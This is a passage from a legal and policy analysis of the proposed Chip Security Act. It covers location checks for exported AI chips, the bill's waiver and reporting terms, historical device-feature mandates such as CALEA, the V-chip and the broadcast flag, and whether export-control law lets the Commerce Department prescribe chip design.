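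The later versions also double the time for the study to two years. If Commerce used all of that time and the two further years allowed for a requirement, the first stronger mechanism would come in about December 2030. An AI chip sold in 2027 could be out of date by then.

The change from "shall" to "may" matters less than it seems, because under the Senate bill the Secretary had to require a mechanism only after finding it "appropriate," and an unwilling Secretary could decline to make that finding. The new wording also lets the Secretary find a mechanism appropriate and still not require it. The bill would give the administration power over future chip designs but would not guarantee that the power was used.

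The Secretary also has limited time to use this power. The amendment says the Secretary "may" act "not later than two years after" completing the assessment, so a company could argue that the power lapses after two years. Because the amendment requires a new assessment every year for three more years, the Secretary would probably have several chances to act. A power with no deadline would be simpler to use, particularly for features that require new silicon.

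### Covered chips, the location record and reports

The bill identifies chips by their codes on the Commerce Control List. Code 3A090 covers advanced AI chips, and 4A090 covers computers that contain them. The June amendment adds related codes and products that are "functionally equivalent or substantially similar." It excludes ordinary central processors, chips that mainly route network traffic, and chips that are neither designed nor marketed for data centers. The bill would cover Nvidia's H200 but generally not graphics cards sold for gaming.

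The requirement would apply to a chip when someone exported it, reexported it or transferred it within a foreign country. A chip already running in Malaysia when the rule took effect, even a smuggled one, would need no mechanism unless it later changed hands or moved to another country.

The amendment leaves Commerce to clarify in the proposed rule which company must provide the mechanism. Commerce might hold a server maker responsible for the Nvidia chips it exports, but the server maker would need Nvidia's firmware and keys to run a location check. A workable rule would probably have to bind both companies.

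The June amendment would also let Commerce verify the ownership and location of exported chips and keep a record of where each one is and who uses it. For this record, Commerce could demand information from anyone involved in designing, making, selling, distributing, guarding or exporting the chips. The 2025 Senate bill had limited such demands to companies with an export license or other authorization. This broader demand is what the Congressional Budget Office counted as a mandate, although the office expected compliance to cost less than $214 million a year because companies would already have the information.

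Keeping the record is optional in every version. Rehman wants it to be compulsory, partly because it could help verify a future international treaty on AI. A record would make enforcement easier, since BIS cannot tell that a chip is missing unless it knows where the chip should be. Its accuracy would depend on the mechanisms that supply its data, and a list based on annual statements could be months out of date.

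The Senate bill required an exporter to report promptly if it obtained credible information that a chip was in the wrong place, had gone to the wrong user or had been tampered with, so a company that never checked might never have anything to report. The March 2026 text instead required a report whenever a mechanism failed to confirm that a chip had not been diverted, after a reasonable time for repairs. That trigger suits location checks much better, because a smuggled chip is more likely to stop responding than to transmit a location in China. The time for repairs also reduces false alarms from ordinary network failures.

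The June amendment kept the better trigger but made the reporting requirement optional by changing "includes" to "may include" in the provision on the final rule. BIS could still require reports under ECRA's general power to demand information, but Congress would no longer require the step that leads from a failed check to an investigation.

### The waiver and the penalties

Cotton's bill had no waiver. The June amendment would let the Secretary of Commerce waive any requirement after consulting the Secretaries of State, Defense and Energy. The Secretary would have to make three findings:

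- the mechanisms place an undue burden on US competitiveness
- requiring them is inconsistent with US national security interests
- BIS's other export powers have not dealt adequately with the volume of foreign chips that escape the requirement

The word "and" joins the findings, so all of them are required, and complaints from Nvidia about lost sales would not be enough. The third finding, the most unusual, concerns rival chips, such as Huawei's, that foreign customers could buy without any mechanism. Read strictly, it would require Commerce to try to restrict those chips before excusing American companies, but the amendment does not define how many foreign chips are a "sufficient volume."

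Commerce would have to send Congress a detailed quantitative analysis at least 30 days before using the waiver. Congress would have time to object but no special power to block the waiver. The July 2025 draft required only seven days' notice.

Anyone who violated the Act or its regulations would face ECRA's existing penalties, including the loss of export rights.

The Congressional Budget Office estimated that BIS would need ten more full-time employees, at an average cost of $240,000 each per year, or $12 million in total through 2031. Its list of their work includes writing the regulations, processing license applications, identifying unlicensed exporters and preparing reports, but not inspecting foreign data centers. If Commerce relied heavily on audits, companies or private auditors would probably have to carry out most of them.

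### What the rules of construction leave open

A rule of construction is an instruction to courts and agencies on how to read a statute. The June amendment has six, all introduced by the words "Nothing in this section may be construed to direct the Secretary to". The most important word is "direct", because it means the Secretary has no duty under the Act to do the listed things, but the rules do not forbid the Secretary to do them.

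Suppose BIS wanted to require that chips bound for Malaysia stop working if they left the country, a restriction called geofencing. Under the June wording, the Act would not oblige BIS to require this, but BIS could still try to require it under ECRA. If the clause read "authorize," BIS could not use the Chip Security Act as its legal basis, though ECRA might still provide one. Only a clause providing that the Secretary "may not" require geofencing under any law would clearly prevent BIS from requiring it.

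The first of the six rules covers mechanisms that may hinder a chip's "capability or functionality," such as kill switches and geofencing, and those that would "meaningfully undermine" its cybersecurity. The basic requirement would hardly support a kill switch anyway, because it concerns verifying whether a chip has been diverted, and switching off the chip doesn't do that. The power to add later mechanisms is broader. The first rule doesn't limit that power, because the rule concerns what the Act would "direct" the Secretary to require, and using the power is optional. A Secretary could argue that geofencing is an enhancement that improves compliance with export law.

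A chip company would answer that Congress mentioned kill switches because it did not want them. A judge might find that persuasive, particularly if the government claimed the power to disable chips worth billions of dollars. But this answer relies on what Congress probably intended, and the government would have the better argument from the text.

Under the second rule, the Act does not direct the Secretary to mandate a location check "that requires physical changes to hardware." The July 2025 draft had referred to any "hardware-based" location mechanism. That phrase might have included a software check that uses a secret key stored in the chip, because the key is part of the hardware, but the new phrase does not include such a check if the chip already has the key. The new wording is therefore compatible with the kind of check Nvidia now offers, and it lets the Secretary consider new circuits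 later without having to require them.

Under the next two rules, the mechanism requirements need not apply to a company that only fabricates chips, such as TSMC, or to products outside AI data centers. The fabricator rule is limited to those requirements, so Commerce could still ask TSMC for information for the location record.

The fifth rule looks like a savings clause, which usually states that nothing in an act limits powers under other laws. But because this one follows the same opening words as the other rules, it provides only that the Act does not direct the Secretary to limit any "other enforcement authority." Congress probably meant the usual version, though even then "enforcement authority" might not include the power to write license conditions. The wording could matter if a company argued that the new Act had replaced BIS's existing powers.

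Under the last rule, which was not in the July 2025 draft, the Act does not direct the Secretary to apply its requirements to covered chips "in the United States." This wording does not forbid the Secretary from doing so, but that makes little difference within the Act, because its requirements apply only to exports, reexports and foreign transfers. The Secretary could not use the Act to regulate a chip sold to a data center in Ohio. The rule would not limit powers under other statutes, so the Pentagon could still require location checks in the chips it buys.

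If the final bill really has changed only slightly, most of this wording should remain. But even a small edit, such as replacing "direct" with "authorize", would be legally important, so the published text will need to be checked word by word.

### Whether location checks are feasible and safe

The chip industry's main objection is that the technology is not ready. The Semiconductor Industry Association, which represents US chip companies, called the mechanisms "new, untested, and potentially infeasible," according to Townhall's *Congress Should Pass a Clean NDAA* (2026), an opinion article by a former congressman.

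Nvidia seems to have been less doubtful in private. It told Representative Bill Foster, one of the bill's original sponsors, that the tracking requirements were technically doable, according to Newsroom America's summary of November 2026 reporting by MIT Technology Review. Nvidia could reconcile this with its 2025 warning to congressional staff by saying that the technology had only just become available. The company called Fleet Intelligence a "new piece of technology" after its chief executive, Jensen Huang, testified on December 3, but the service was already about a year old.

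The objection that software checks are infeasible is therefore no longer convincing for Nvidia's recent chips. It is still fair to call the checks untested, because the users of Fleet Intelligence so far have had reasons to cooperate with Nvidia, and a smuggler would not. The bill partly addresses the feasibility objection by limiting the first rule to feasible techniques and allowing audits for chips that cannot perform a secure check.

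Critics worry that hackers could exploit a function added for the government. Nvidia has made this argument about kill switches, but a location check carries much less of that risk. The June amendment would require Commerce to examine whether later mechanisms could introduce new vulnerabilities, and to prioritize reducing cybersecurity and confidentiality risks.

Another risk, which has received less attention, is that a government list showing where every exported AI chip is and who uses it would interest foreign intelligence services and could reveal a company's plans to its competitors. Commerce could reduce this risk by recording only the country or approved site where each chip is located, which would usually be enough to detect smuggling.

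The former congressman is more worried about lost customers. In 1998 he voted for a defense bill that put commercial satellites under the same export rules as missiles. Foreign manufacturers responded by building satellites without American parts and advertising them as free of US controls. He fears that buyers of AI chips will also avoid American products, and notes that Huawei shipped 572,000 AI processors in China in the first half of 2026, up from more than 300,000 a year earlier.

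Those sales are weak evidence about location checks because they took place in China, where the US government had restricted Nvidia's best chips and Beijing had discouraged companies from buying the permitted ones. The satellite case is more relevant, because it shows that foreign buyers may redesign products to avoid American rules. But the satellite rules made exports harder, while the June amendment calls for Commerce to recommend looser controls for chips that include a mechanism. A buyer in Malaysia that now waits months for a license might accept a location check to get the chips sooner, but a buyer in Germany needs no license today and so would gain nothing by accepting one.

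## How earlier laws required features in devices

The Chip Security Act would follow earlier federal laws that required electronic devices to have particular functions. Since 1962 Congress has passed statutes describing functions that televisions, digital audio recorders and telephone networks must have. Two well-known attempts to introduce features without such a statute failed. In the 1990s the government promoted the Clipper encryption chip through purchasing and export policy, but almost nobody bought it. In 2003 the FCC ordered copy protection in digital televisions, but a court struck down the order.

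### Television tuners

American television in the 1950s had 12 channels on very high frequencies (VHF) and 70 on ultrahigh frequencies (UHF), but most sets could receive only VHF. Broadcasters saw little point in starting UHF stations that few people could watch, and viewers had little reason to pay for a UHF tuner when there were so few UHF stations. Congress tried to solve this problem with the All-Channel Receiver Act of 1962.

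The act, in the U.S. Code (2011), lets the FCC require that televisions "be capable of adequately receiving all frequencies" it has allocated to television. It covers sets shipped across state lines or imported for sale to the public, and a companion section forbids shipping or importing sets that break the FCC's rules. Manufacturers therefore had to change the sets they sold in the United States. It is unclear whether BIS can require Nvidia to change the chips it sells domestically.

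Tamm (1980) recounts in *Electronic Industries Association Consumer Electronics Group v. Federal Communications Commission* that Congress chose the word "adequately" carefully. The original bill would have let the FCC set "minimum performance standards" for televisions. An executive at the manufacturer RCA warned that this could lead the FCC to regulate television design far beyond tuners, and a House committee removed the phrase. The FCC's chairman, Newton Minow, then complained that companies might sell sets that could barely pick up UHF. The Senate added "adequately" after he promised to regulate only two properties of the tuner and to require no more than the average set on the market could already do.

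One of the two properties was noise, the interference that a tuner's own circuits add to the picture. The FCC first capped it at 18 decibels, then in 1978 lowered the cap to 14 and ordered a further cut to 12 for new designs from October 1982. It admitted that no production model had yet reached 12 decibels without other drawbacks, but expected the deadline to encourage the necessary engineering.

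The federal appeals court in Washington struck down the 12-decibel limit in 1980, over one judge's dissent. The court held that, given what Minow had promised, the FCC could tighten its standard as technology improved but could not demand performance that existing technology did not allow. The FCC's forecast turned out to be right. *UHF Noise Figure* (Quello, 1982), a statement by one of the FCC's commissioners, reports that by November 1982 manufacturers had shown that 12 decibels was well within the state of the art.

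So an agency can correctly predict where technology is heading and still lack the power to require that technology. Under a similarly limited statute, the Commerce Department could not order tamper-resistant usage meters before chip designers knew how to build them. The feasibility limit on the Chip Security Act's first requirement would have much the same effect.

The 1962 act gave the FCC broader authority when it wanted to require digital tuners. Congress had set a target of ending analog broadcasts by the end of 2006, but Americans bought only about 200,000 digital tuners in 2001. In 2002 the FCC ordered manufacturers to put one in every television of 13 inches or more, in stages between July 2004 and July 2007. The manufacturers' trade association sued, arguing that Congress had only UHF in mind in 1962.

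Roberts (2003), in *Consumer Electronics Association v. Federal Communications Commission*, rejected that argument for the same appeals court. John Roberts, now the Chief Justice, reasoned that Congress could have limited the law to UHF but had instead written "all frequencies." He wrote that courts should apply broad words broadly, including to situations that Congress did not foresee. He was applying a rule of deference to agencies that the Supreme Court has since abandoned, but he thought the text was plain in any case.

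The association also objected that 85% of households had cable or satellite television and would pay for a tuner they did not need. Roberts answered that a power to require features implies that some buyers will pay for things they do not want. The FCC expected a digital tuner to add $50 to $75 to the price of a set by 2007, while the association put the initial cost at $200 and expected it not to fall. The court found the FCC's cost analysis thin but adequate, because nobody had certain figures for a new technology.

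Together, the two decisions suggest that a statute can cover technology Congress did not anticipate, but only if the technology performs the function the statute describes. A statute that let Commerce require chips to be capable of verifying their location would probably cover a better verification method invented in 2030, but it would not cover a meter that reported what the chip was computing.

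### Copy limits in digital recorders

The Audio Home Recording Act of 1992 left much less for an agency to decide. Digital tape recorders could make perfect copies of compact discs, and record companies feared that people would copy the copies indefinitely. The act forbids anyone to import, manufacture or distribute a digital audio recorder that lacks the Serial Copy Management System or an equivalent.

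A recorder with this system reads a code in the incoming digital signal. If the code marks the music as a protected original, the recorder copies it and labels the new recording as a copy. It will not copy a recording that already has this label. The owner of a compact disc can therefore make any number of copies from the disc but cannot make digital copies of those copies.

Congress named the Serial Copy Management System in the Audio Home Recording Act of 1992, so nobody had to argue about whether a general power covered it. Copyright owners can sue over digital audio recorders without the system and recover up to $2,500 per device. Manufacturers accepted the requirement and agreed to pay royalties on recorders in return for protection from copyright suits over home taping.

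The act defined the covered devices too narrowly to keep up with the technology. In 1999 a federal appeals court held that the Rio, an early portable MP3 player, was not a digital audio recording device. The Rio copied music from a computer's hard drive, and the act did not count a hard drive full of assorted files and programs as a music recording. Listeners soon moved to computers and players like the Rio, which did not have to limit copying. The June 2026 version of the Chip Security Act guards against this problem by covering close equivalents of the listed chips.

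### Wiretaps in telephone networks

The Communications Assistance for Law Enforcement Act of 1994 (CALEA) is the closest precedent for a feature that serves the government rather than the customer. Before it passed, telephone companies had to help police carry out lawful wiretaps, but it was unsettled whether they also had to design their networks to make wiretaps possible. Digital switching and mobile phones were making this question a practical problem.

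CALEA requires telephone companies to be able to isolate a suspect's calls and deliver them, with information about who called whom, to officers with legal authority to listen. Companies must modify their equipment for this purpose wherever it is "reasonably achievable," according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Communications Assistance for Law Enforcement Act*. Equipment manufacturers must supply them with the necessary features at a reasonable price. A court can fine a company up to $10,000 for each day it fails to comply.

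That division of duties would suit AI chips, since a location check needs the cooperation of both the designer and the data center's operator.

Congress also limited what officials could demand under CALEA. The law "does not authorize any law enforcement agency or officer" to require a specific design of equipment, services or features, or to prohibit a company from adopting a technology (U.S. Code, 2013). Companies must provide the capability, industry bodies write the technical standards for it, and the FCC can step in if the standards are missing or deficient. These limits on officials are firmer than the rules of construction in the June version of the Chip Security Act.

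Even so, the FBI and the telephone industry fought for years over which wiretapping capabilities the act required. The Center for Democracy and Technology, a civil liberties group, argues in *CALEA Background* (2010) that Congress meant to preserve the government's wiretapping abilities and that the FBI used the act to expand them. It cites the use of wireless phones as tracking devices as one example. The industry standard required carriers to report which antenna a mobile phone was using at the start and end of a call. In 2000 the appeals court in Washington upheld that requirement, but it set aside several other capabilities that the FCC had ordered at the FBI's request, because the FCC had not justified them properly. A ban on dictating designs evidently does not stop officials from seeking a more intrusive function through the standards process.

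CALEA also allowed the FBI to pay for changes to newer equipment if a carrier could not reasonably comply otherwise, according to the Justice Department Office of the Inspector General's *The Implementation of the Communications Assistance for Law Enforcement Act*. In September 1996, Congress created a fund for such payments, with an initial $60 million, open to manufacturers as well as carriers.

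### The V-chip

In the Telecommunications Act of 1996, Congress ordered the FCC to require a blocking function, known as the V-chip, in televisions with screens of 13 inches or more. The V-chip had to let viewers "block display of all programs with a common rating," according to the Federal Register (1998), which published the FCC's rule. The 1962 tuner law, by contrast, only authorizes the FCC to impose a requirement.

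The V-chip could block a program only if the broadcaster transmitted a rating, much as a location check depends on landmark servers outside the chip. Congress provided that if the industry failed to produce acceptable ratings, the FCC would write guidelines and make broadcasters transmit the ratings. According to notes in the U.S. Code, this part never took effect, because the FCC approved the industry's voluntary system on March 12, 1998. The duty on manufacturers remains, and the version of the rule in the eCFR, the online edition of federal regulations, applies it to digital televisions.

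Television owners can choose whether to turn on the V-chip, but the owner of an AI chip could not opt out of a compulsory location check. So although the V-chip helps show how Congress grants power over a product's design, it is poor evidence of how customers would react to a feature that monitors them.

Congress has required other television features in the same way. In 1990 it required built-in decoders for closed captions, and in 2010 it extended the requirement to smaller screens where achievable. The 2010 law also requires controls that blind people can use, but forbids the FCC from specifying the technical standards for them.

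### The Clipper chip and key recovery

The National Security Agency designed the Clipper chip to encrypt telephone calls strongly while still letting police decrypt them. Government-approved agents would hold the parts of each chip's key in escrow and release them to officers with legal authority for a wiretap. The government never ordered anyone to use the chip.

The Commerce Department adopted the design as a federal standard in February 1994. *Approval of Federal Information Processing Standards Publication 185, Escrowed Encryption Standard (EES)* (1994), the notice from the department's standards institute, NIST, calls use of the chip "totally voluntary," even for federal agencies. The standard was meant to make the devices easier for agencies to buy. The encryption method was kept secret so that nobody could build a compatible device without the escrow feature. NIST estimated that the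 escrow system would cost about $14 million to set up and $16 million a year to run.

NIST received comments from 22 industry organizations and 276 individuals, nearly all opposed. About 200 of the individuals wanted a guarantee that the standard was not a first step toward banning other encryption. NIST replied that the administration would not propose any law to limit encryption.

Federal demand alone did not bring the unpopular Clipper chip into wide private use, and buyers chose other products. The FBI bought about 9,000 Clipper telephone devices to get a market started, but companies built little else with the chip. According to the Center for Cybersecurity Policy, only one commercial phone ever included it, and an AT&T researcher found a serious design flaw in 1994. *The US government bids adieu to Clipper Chip* reports that the government formally retired the standard as obsolete in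 2015. A purchase term for AI chips might do better, because data centers have far fewer alternatives to Nvidia than telephone users had to Clipper.

The government next used export policy to influence companies' product plans. Under the Bureau of Export Administration's *Encryption Items Transferred From the U.S. Munitions List* (1996), manufacturers could export 56-bit encryption that lacked key recovery if they committed to developing and selling products that had it. Each manufacturer had to submit a business plan, which the agency, now called BIS, would judge partly on the scale of the company's research and marketing. Permission lasted six months at a time, and renewal depended on whether the company had met the milestones in its plan.

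A company that already had a product with key recovery could export it to all but seven countries after a single review if it named an acceptable agent to hold the keys. Companies had no such obligations within the United States. When Vice President Gore announced the policy, he promised that domestic use of key recovery would be voluntary (IEEE, 1996).

The government dropped the business plans and six-month reviews in December 1998. *A Milestone in Encryption Control* argues that the decisive factor in key escrow's failure was industry's warning that it would limit the global growth of US technology companies. If so, the policy ended for commercial and political reasons, not because a court found that the agency had exceeded its powers.

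### The broadcast flag

The FCC claimed the power to require that devices obey the broadcast flag, a code in the signal of a digital broadcast. Film studios and broadcasters feared that viewers would share digital programs over the internet. In November 2003 the FCC ruled that any device able to receive digital broadcasts, including a computer with a tuner, must recognize the flag and restrict its owner's ability to redistribute the flagged program. The rule covered devices made from July 1, 2005.

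Nine library and consumer groups sued. One member, a university library in North Carolina, was helping a professor put clips from a Spanish-language talk show online for a language course, and the flag would probably have stopped it.

No statute mentioned the broadcast flag or anything like it. The FCC relied on its "ancillary jurisdiction," an implied power to issue rules that help it carry out its express duties. Commissioner Kathleen Abernathy, who voted for the rule, had earlier expressed concern about whether the FCC had the power to issue it or should leave the matter to Congress.

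The appeals court in Washington decided *American Library Association v. Federal Communications Commission* in May 2005. Judge Harry Edwards's opinion, available on FindLaw, begins with the principle that an agency has only the powers Congress gives it. The FCC had asked the court to defer to its reading of the Communications Act. Edwards replied that courts defer to an agency only in areas Congress has delegated to it, so the court had to decide for itself whether Congress had delegated this one.

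Edwards then applied a two-part test that the Supreme Court had developed for cable television. Ancillary rules must concern a subject within the FCC's general authority, which is communication by wire or radio, and must be reasonably related to one of the agency's express responsibilities. The Supreme Court had upheld some cable rules under this test and struck down others. It had been cautious even though cable television plainly is communication by wire, so Edwards concluded that his court should be at least as cautious about devices in people's homes.

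The rule failed the first part of the test because the flag took effect only after the transmission was over, when the owner tried to pass the program on. By then the television was no longer engaged in communication by radio, so the FCC's general authority did not extend to it. The flag did not change the broadcast or affect whether a television could receive it.

The FCC's best textual argument was that the act defines communication to include "apparatus." Edwards answered that the definition covers only apparatus "incidental to" a transmission. If the definition covered any device that could receive a signal, he reasoned, the first part of the test would exclude almost nothing. The FCC also conceded that it had never used its ancillary power this way in the act's 70-year history. It could not argue that the rule was allowed because no law forbade it, since courts do not presume that an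 agency has a power just because Congress has not withheld it.

Edwards found confirmation in two later statutes that the FCC had no general power over receivers. The 1962 tuner law gave the FCC a narrow power over television design, after Congress had deliberately removed a broader one. A 1982 law let the FCC require home electronics to withstand radio interference, an authority described in the accompanying report as "now necessary." Neither law would have made much sense if the FCC had already had a general power.

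TV Technology's *Appeals Court Strikes Down Broadcast Flag* reported that the broadcasters' association said it would ask Congress to authorize the flag, but Congress never authorized it. In 2013, the same court again rejected the FCC's use of ancillary power when it vacated an order that limited how satellite companies could protect programs from copying. The judges repeated that such power is not "unrestrained authority," according to Courthouse News.

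### How far the pattern applies to AI chips

In each of these cases where a feature became compulsory, Congress had first granted a power over the design or capabilities of the equipment, though it did not always have to name the feature. The digital tuner is one example, and car safety law is a stronger one. Under a 1966 act, the Transportation Department sets safety standards for new cars, and in 1984 it used that general power to require automatic restraints such as airbags, which the act did not mention. The FCC lost the broadcast flag case because its general power covered communication, and it tried to regulate devices that were not engaged in communication.

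ECRA also mainly regulates activities, namely exports, reexports and transfers. A chip running in an Ohio data center is not being exported, just as a television replaying a program is not receiving a broadcast. If BIS used its power to "require measures for compliance" to mandate a location check in that chip, a challenger could cite the broadcast flag decision as a close precedent.

The precedent is weaker for a chip bound for Malaysia. BIS would be setting terms for a shipment it could refuse, while the FCC had no comparable approval to grant or withhold. Authority under ECRA also continues after delivery, whereas the FCC's general authority ended with the transmission. Most of the laws described here regulated consumer goods and telephone service inside the United States, so they are an uncertain guide to national security licensing. A specific statute also does not prove that an agency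 needed one, since Congress may legislate to force an agency to act or to settle doubt about its authority.

The courts in the digital tuner and broadcast flag cases gave more weight to laws Congress had passed than to bills it had not, which could matter for the Chip Security Act. In the tuner case, the manufacturers pointed out that Congress had twice considered a tuner mandate without enacting one. Roberts gave this little weight, because Congress may fail to pass a bill for many reasons, including a belief that existing law already covers the matter. In the broadcast flag case, Edwards treated later laws that Congress had passed as evidence that the FCC had previously lacked the power. BIS could therefore still argue that ECRA was enough if the Chip Security Act failed, but if it passed, a chip company could cite it as a sign that Congress thought ECRA was insufficient. This makes the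 bill's unclear savings clause more important.

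## Does the power to license exports include the power to prescribe a chip's design?

BIS can refuse to let Nvidia export an advanced chip. Those who think existing law suffices argue that BIS can therefore also require the chip to have certain functions before it is exported. Those who want new legislation reply that Congress gave BIS power over where goods go, not over how they are designed. No court appears to have decided the question for AI chips. A ruling would probably depend on how much BIS had required, because the Supreme Court's recent decisions leave agencies fairly free to use powers that Congress plainly gave them, but make it much harder for agencies to derive large new powers from general statutory language.

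### The broad reading and the narrow reading

On the broad reading of ECRA, the power to refuse a license includes the power to attach terms about the product, since an exporter that dislikes the terms is no worse off than if BIS had refused. ECRA expressly allows "conditions" without listing which ones are permitted. BIS's January 2026 rule for China already requires exporters to send samples to a laboratory. BIS also describes controlled chips by their technical properties, and the ability to answer a location check would be one more.

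This reading needs a limit. If BIS could attach any term to an export license, it could require Nvidia to move its headquarters to Ohio to get one. BIS also cannot safely argue that a greater power always includes a lesser one. In *Learning Resources v. Trump*, the tariff case, the government argued that a President who may compel or prohibit imports must be able to take the milder step of taxing them. The U.S. Supreme Court (2026) disagreed, because a tariff raises revenue and so differs in kind from a ban. BIS would do better to rely on the word "conditions" and to show that each condition serves one of ECRA's stated aims.

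On the narrow reading, Congress authorized BIS to control transfers of goods but not how the goods are engineered. Designers settle a chip's circuits long before anyone ships it, and ECRA's separate list of activities that BIS may control does not include designing chips for general sale. When Congress wanted televisions or telephone networks to have a particular capability, it described that capability. On this reading, the license conditions Congress had in mind in ECRA would concern who receives the goods and what they do with them.

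Taken strictly, the narrow reading would bar BIS from doing things it plainly may do. BIS can license a slower chip and refuse a faster one, which is a decision about the product, and Nvidia designed the A800 in response to such a decision. In *Learning Resources*, Justice Elena Kagan, joined by Justices Sonia Sotomayor and Ketanji Brown Jackson, accepted that a power to regulate importation covers "quantity or quality limits" on foreign goods, such as quotas and quarantines. A limit on the quality of exports looks like the same kind of rule, although she was interpreting IEEPA, and ECRA is worded differently.

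The dispute is whether BIS is deciding which chips may leave the country or which chips a company may make. BIS can say it is regulating only exports as long as Nvidia can lawfully build a chip without a governance feature and sell it in the United States.

### Who decides what ECRA means

For 40 years, courts accepted an agency's reasonable reading of an ambiguous statute, under a rule known as *Chevron* deference. The Supreme Court ended that practice in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024), and judges must now decide for themselves what a statute means. BIS would therefore have to show that the best reading of "conditions" includes terms about design, not just that the word could be read that way.

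Cremean (2025), in *AI Export Controls*, notes that policymakers drafted ECRA broadly so that agencies could interpret it expansively. Before 2024, this would have been a strong argument for BIS. It still has some force, because *Loper Bright* also requires courts to respect a real grant of discretion. If Congress has left a choice to an agency, a judge identifies its limits and checks that the agency reasoned sensibly within them.

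ECRA appears to give BIS discretion to choose the conditions for a particular license and to create exceptions "as warranted." A judge would decide whether a condition may concern a chip's functions at all. If it may, BIS would decide, for example, whether chips bound for Malaysia need a location check.

According to The Daily Signal, the legal scholar Adrian Vermeule predicts that *Loper Bright* will have limited practical effects because courts can still defer to an agency when it applies the law to particular facts. That deference would help BIS more with individual licenses, which depend on facts about a buyer and a destination, than with a rule for every chip, where the dispute would be almost entirely about what the statute means.

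### When a power is too large for general words

Under the major questions doctrine, BIS would need clear authorization from Congress if the power it claims is consequential enough. In *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022), the Environmental Protection Agency relied on its authority to determine the "best system of emission reduction" for power plants. The Supreme Court held that this phrase did not let the agency force a nationwide shift away from coal. The phrase could be defined broadly enough to include such a shift, but the Court required clearer authorization for something so consequential.

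Two Supreme Court decisions on COVID-19 vaccine rules, both from January 2022, suggest that a chip design requirement would be more likely to survive as a condition of an export license than as a rule for domestic sales. The Court blocked a workplace vaccine rule covering 84 million Americans, although the agency behind it had power to ensure "safe and healthful working conditions." It upheld a vaccine rule for millions of health workers under a general power to set safety requirements for health facilities. Those facilities had chosen to take part in federal health programs and already followed many federal safety rules. A company applying for an export license is in a similar position because it is seeking a permission that has long come with conditions, while a company selling chips to a data center in Ohio is more like an ordinary employer.

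Justices Neil Gorsuch and Brett Kavanaugh disagreed about the result in *Learning Resources*, but they looked for the same four clues:

- whether the government is claiming a new power under an old statute
- how earlier officials understood the statute
- whether the subject is outside the agency's expertise
- whether the government relies on an obscure or minor provision

Gorsuch added that broad, general wording can also be too unclear to support an extraordinary power.

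The money at stake also matters. Chief Justice John Roberts compared the tariffs, which the government expected to cut the deficit by $4 trillion, with earlier major questions cases that involved $430 billion in student debt, nearly $50 billion in a dispute over evictions, and billions of dollars in compliance costs for power plants. A location check would cost very little by comparison, judging by the Congressional Budget Office's cost estimate for the Chip Security Act's information requirements. A challenger would have to argue that government tracking of AI hardware is politically significant even if it costs little.

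### Whether national security is different

In a solo concurrence in *FCC v. Consumers' Research*, a June 2025 case about telephone subsidies, Justice Kavanaugh argued that the major questions doctrine should not apply to national security or foreign policy. He reasoned that the doctrine is partly a guess about what Congress would want, and that in those fields Congress usually wants the President to have "substantial authority and flexibility." The Court considered the idea eight months later in *Learning Resources* and split into three groups of three.

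Roberts applied the major questions doctrine to the tariffs, but only Gorsuch and Justice Amy Coney Barrett joined those parts of his opinion (The Regulatory Review, *The Tariff Case and the Major Questions Doctrine*, 2026). He rejected a foreign affairs exception to the doctrine, at least for tariffs. The government had conceded that the President has no peacetime tariff power of his own, and Roberts left open what might be true of "other powers that implicate foreign affairs."

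Gorsuch would relax the doctrine only where the President has some independent constitutional power over the subject. That exception may not cover BIS's export rules, because the Constitution gives Congress the power to regulate foreign commerce, and Gorsuch quoted a scholar who thinks the President has no independent power to regulate it directly. But the government could answer that keeping military technology from an adversary also involves the President's powers as commander in chief.

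Barrett sees the doctrine as an ordinary way of reading words in context, and she thinks a clue "less obvious" than an express statement can be enough. She might well accept ECRA's reference to license conditions as authority for a modest rule.

Kagan, Sotomayor and Jackson did not use the major questions doctrine, while Kavanaugh and Justices Clarence Thomas and Samuel Alito would not apply it to foreign affairs statutes. Kavanaugh therefore counted six Justices who would not apply it in a foreign affairs case, and he called whether it applies there at least an open question. The legal blog The Volokh Conspiracy (2026) notes that four opinions embraced the doctrine in different ways. Del Terzo (2026), in *Article I and the Major Questions Doctrine After Learning Resources*, likewise considers its future far from settled.

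If Kavanaugh's count is right, BIS would probably not need an especially clear statute to defend a rule for chips that cross a border. It would still not be guaranteed six votes, because Kagan's group used ordinary methods of interpretation in the tariff case and ruled against the President.

Chips that stay in the United States are a harder case even for Kavanaugh's group. He accepted that foreign policy measures often have large effects at home, but he stressed that the tariffs did not apply to goods produced in America. Gorsuch worried that an exception for anything with a foreign policy purpose might have covered the power plant rule, since climate change is a global problem. A court that shared this worry would be unlikely to treat a sale between two American companies as foreign affairs just because someone might later smuggle the chip abroad.

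### Whether Congress could hand over the power

Even a clear statute can be invalid if Congress has given away its lawmaking power. In *FCC v. Consumers' Research* (2025), the U.S. Supreme Court kept the lenient test it has used since 1928, which requires Congress to supply an "intelligible principle", meaning a general policy for the agency to pursue and boundaries on its authority. Congress must give an agency more guidance for a decision that affects the whole economy than for a narrow technical one. The Court applied this test to uphold charges on telephone companies that the FCC resets every quarter without a fixed cap.

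As a law about exports, ECRA should survive a nondelegation challenge, because it states the policy it serves and limits its reach to goods that cross a border. According to the Yale Journal on Regulation, the Court is losing interest in reviving a stricter nondelegation test, probably because *Loper Bright* and the major questions doctrine already address the concern behind it. Kavanaugh gave much the same explanation in his 2025 concurrence, according to *Loper Surfaces in FCC v. Consumers’ Research*, published by the Americans for Prosperity Foundation.

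The stricter view still matters for chips sold domestically. Dissenting in *Learning Resources*, Thomas argued that Congress may freely delegate its power over foreign commerce but may not delegate, even explicitly, the power to make rules for private conduct at home. On his theory, BIS could set terms for exports, but only Congress could require a feature in chips that Americans sell to one another. No other Justice joined that dissent, but a judge who wanted to avoid the constitutional question would have a reason to read ECRA as covering only exports and foreign transfers.

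In *Consumers' Research*, the U.S. Supreme Court allowed a private company to manage the telephone fund and project its expenses because nothing the company recommends takes effect without the FCC's approval. BIS could similarly let Nvidia operate the landmark servers for location checks and report chips that fail to respond, as long as BIS decided what to do about them. A federal rule that let Nvidia decide which customers lost the use of their chips would be much more vulnerable to legal challenge.

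### A location check in a single license

Suppose BIS licenses the export of 1,000 chips to a named data center in Malaysia on condition that the chips regularly respond to a landmark server. BIS would be using its express power to set conditions, on a subject it knows well, and the exporter could decline the license. The narrow reading is least convincing here because the check enforces a limit on transfers that everyone agrees BIS may impose.

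BIS could also argue that checking on goods after delivery is a normal part of licensing. Kavanaugh used similar reasoning in the tariff case, citing *Hamdi v. Rumsfeld* (2004). The Court's lead opinion in *Hamdi* found that a general authorization to use military force included detaining enemy fighters, because detention is a normal part of war.

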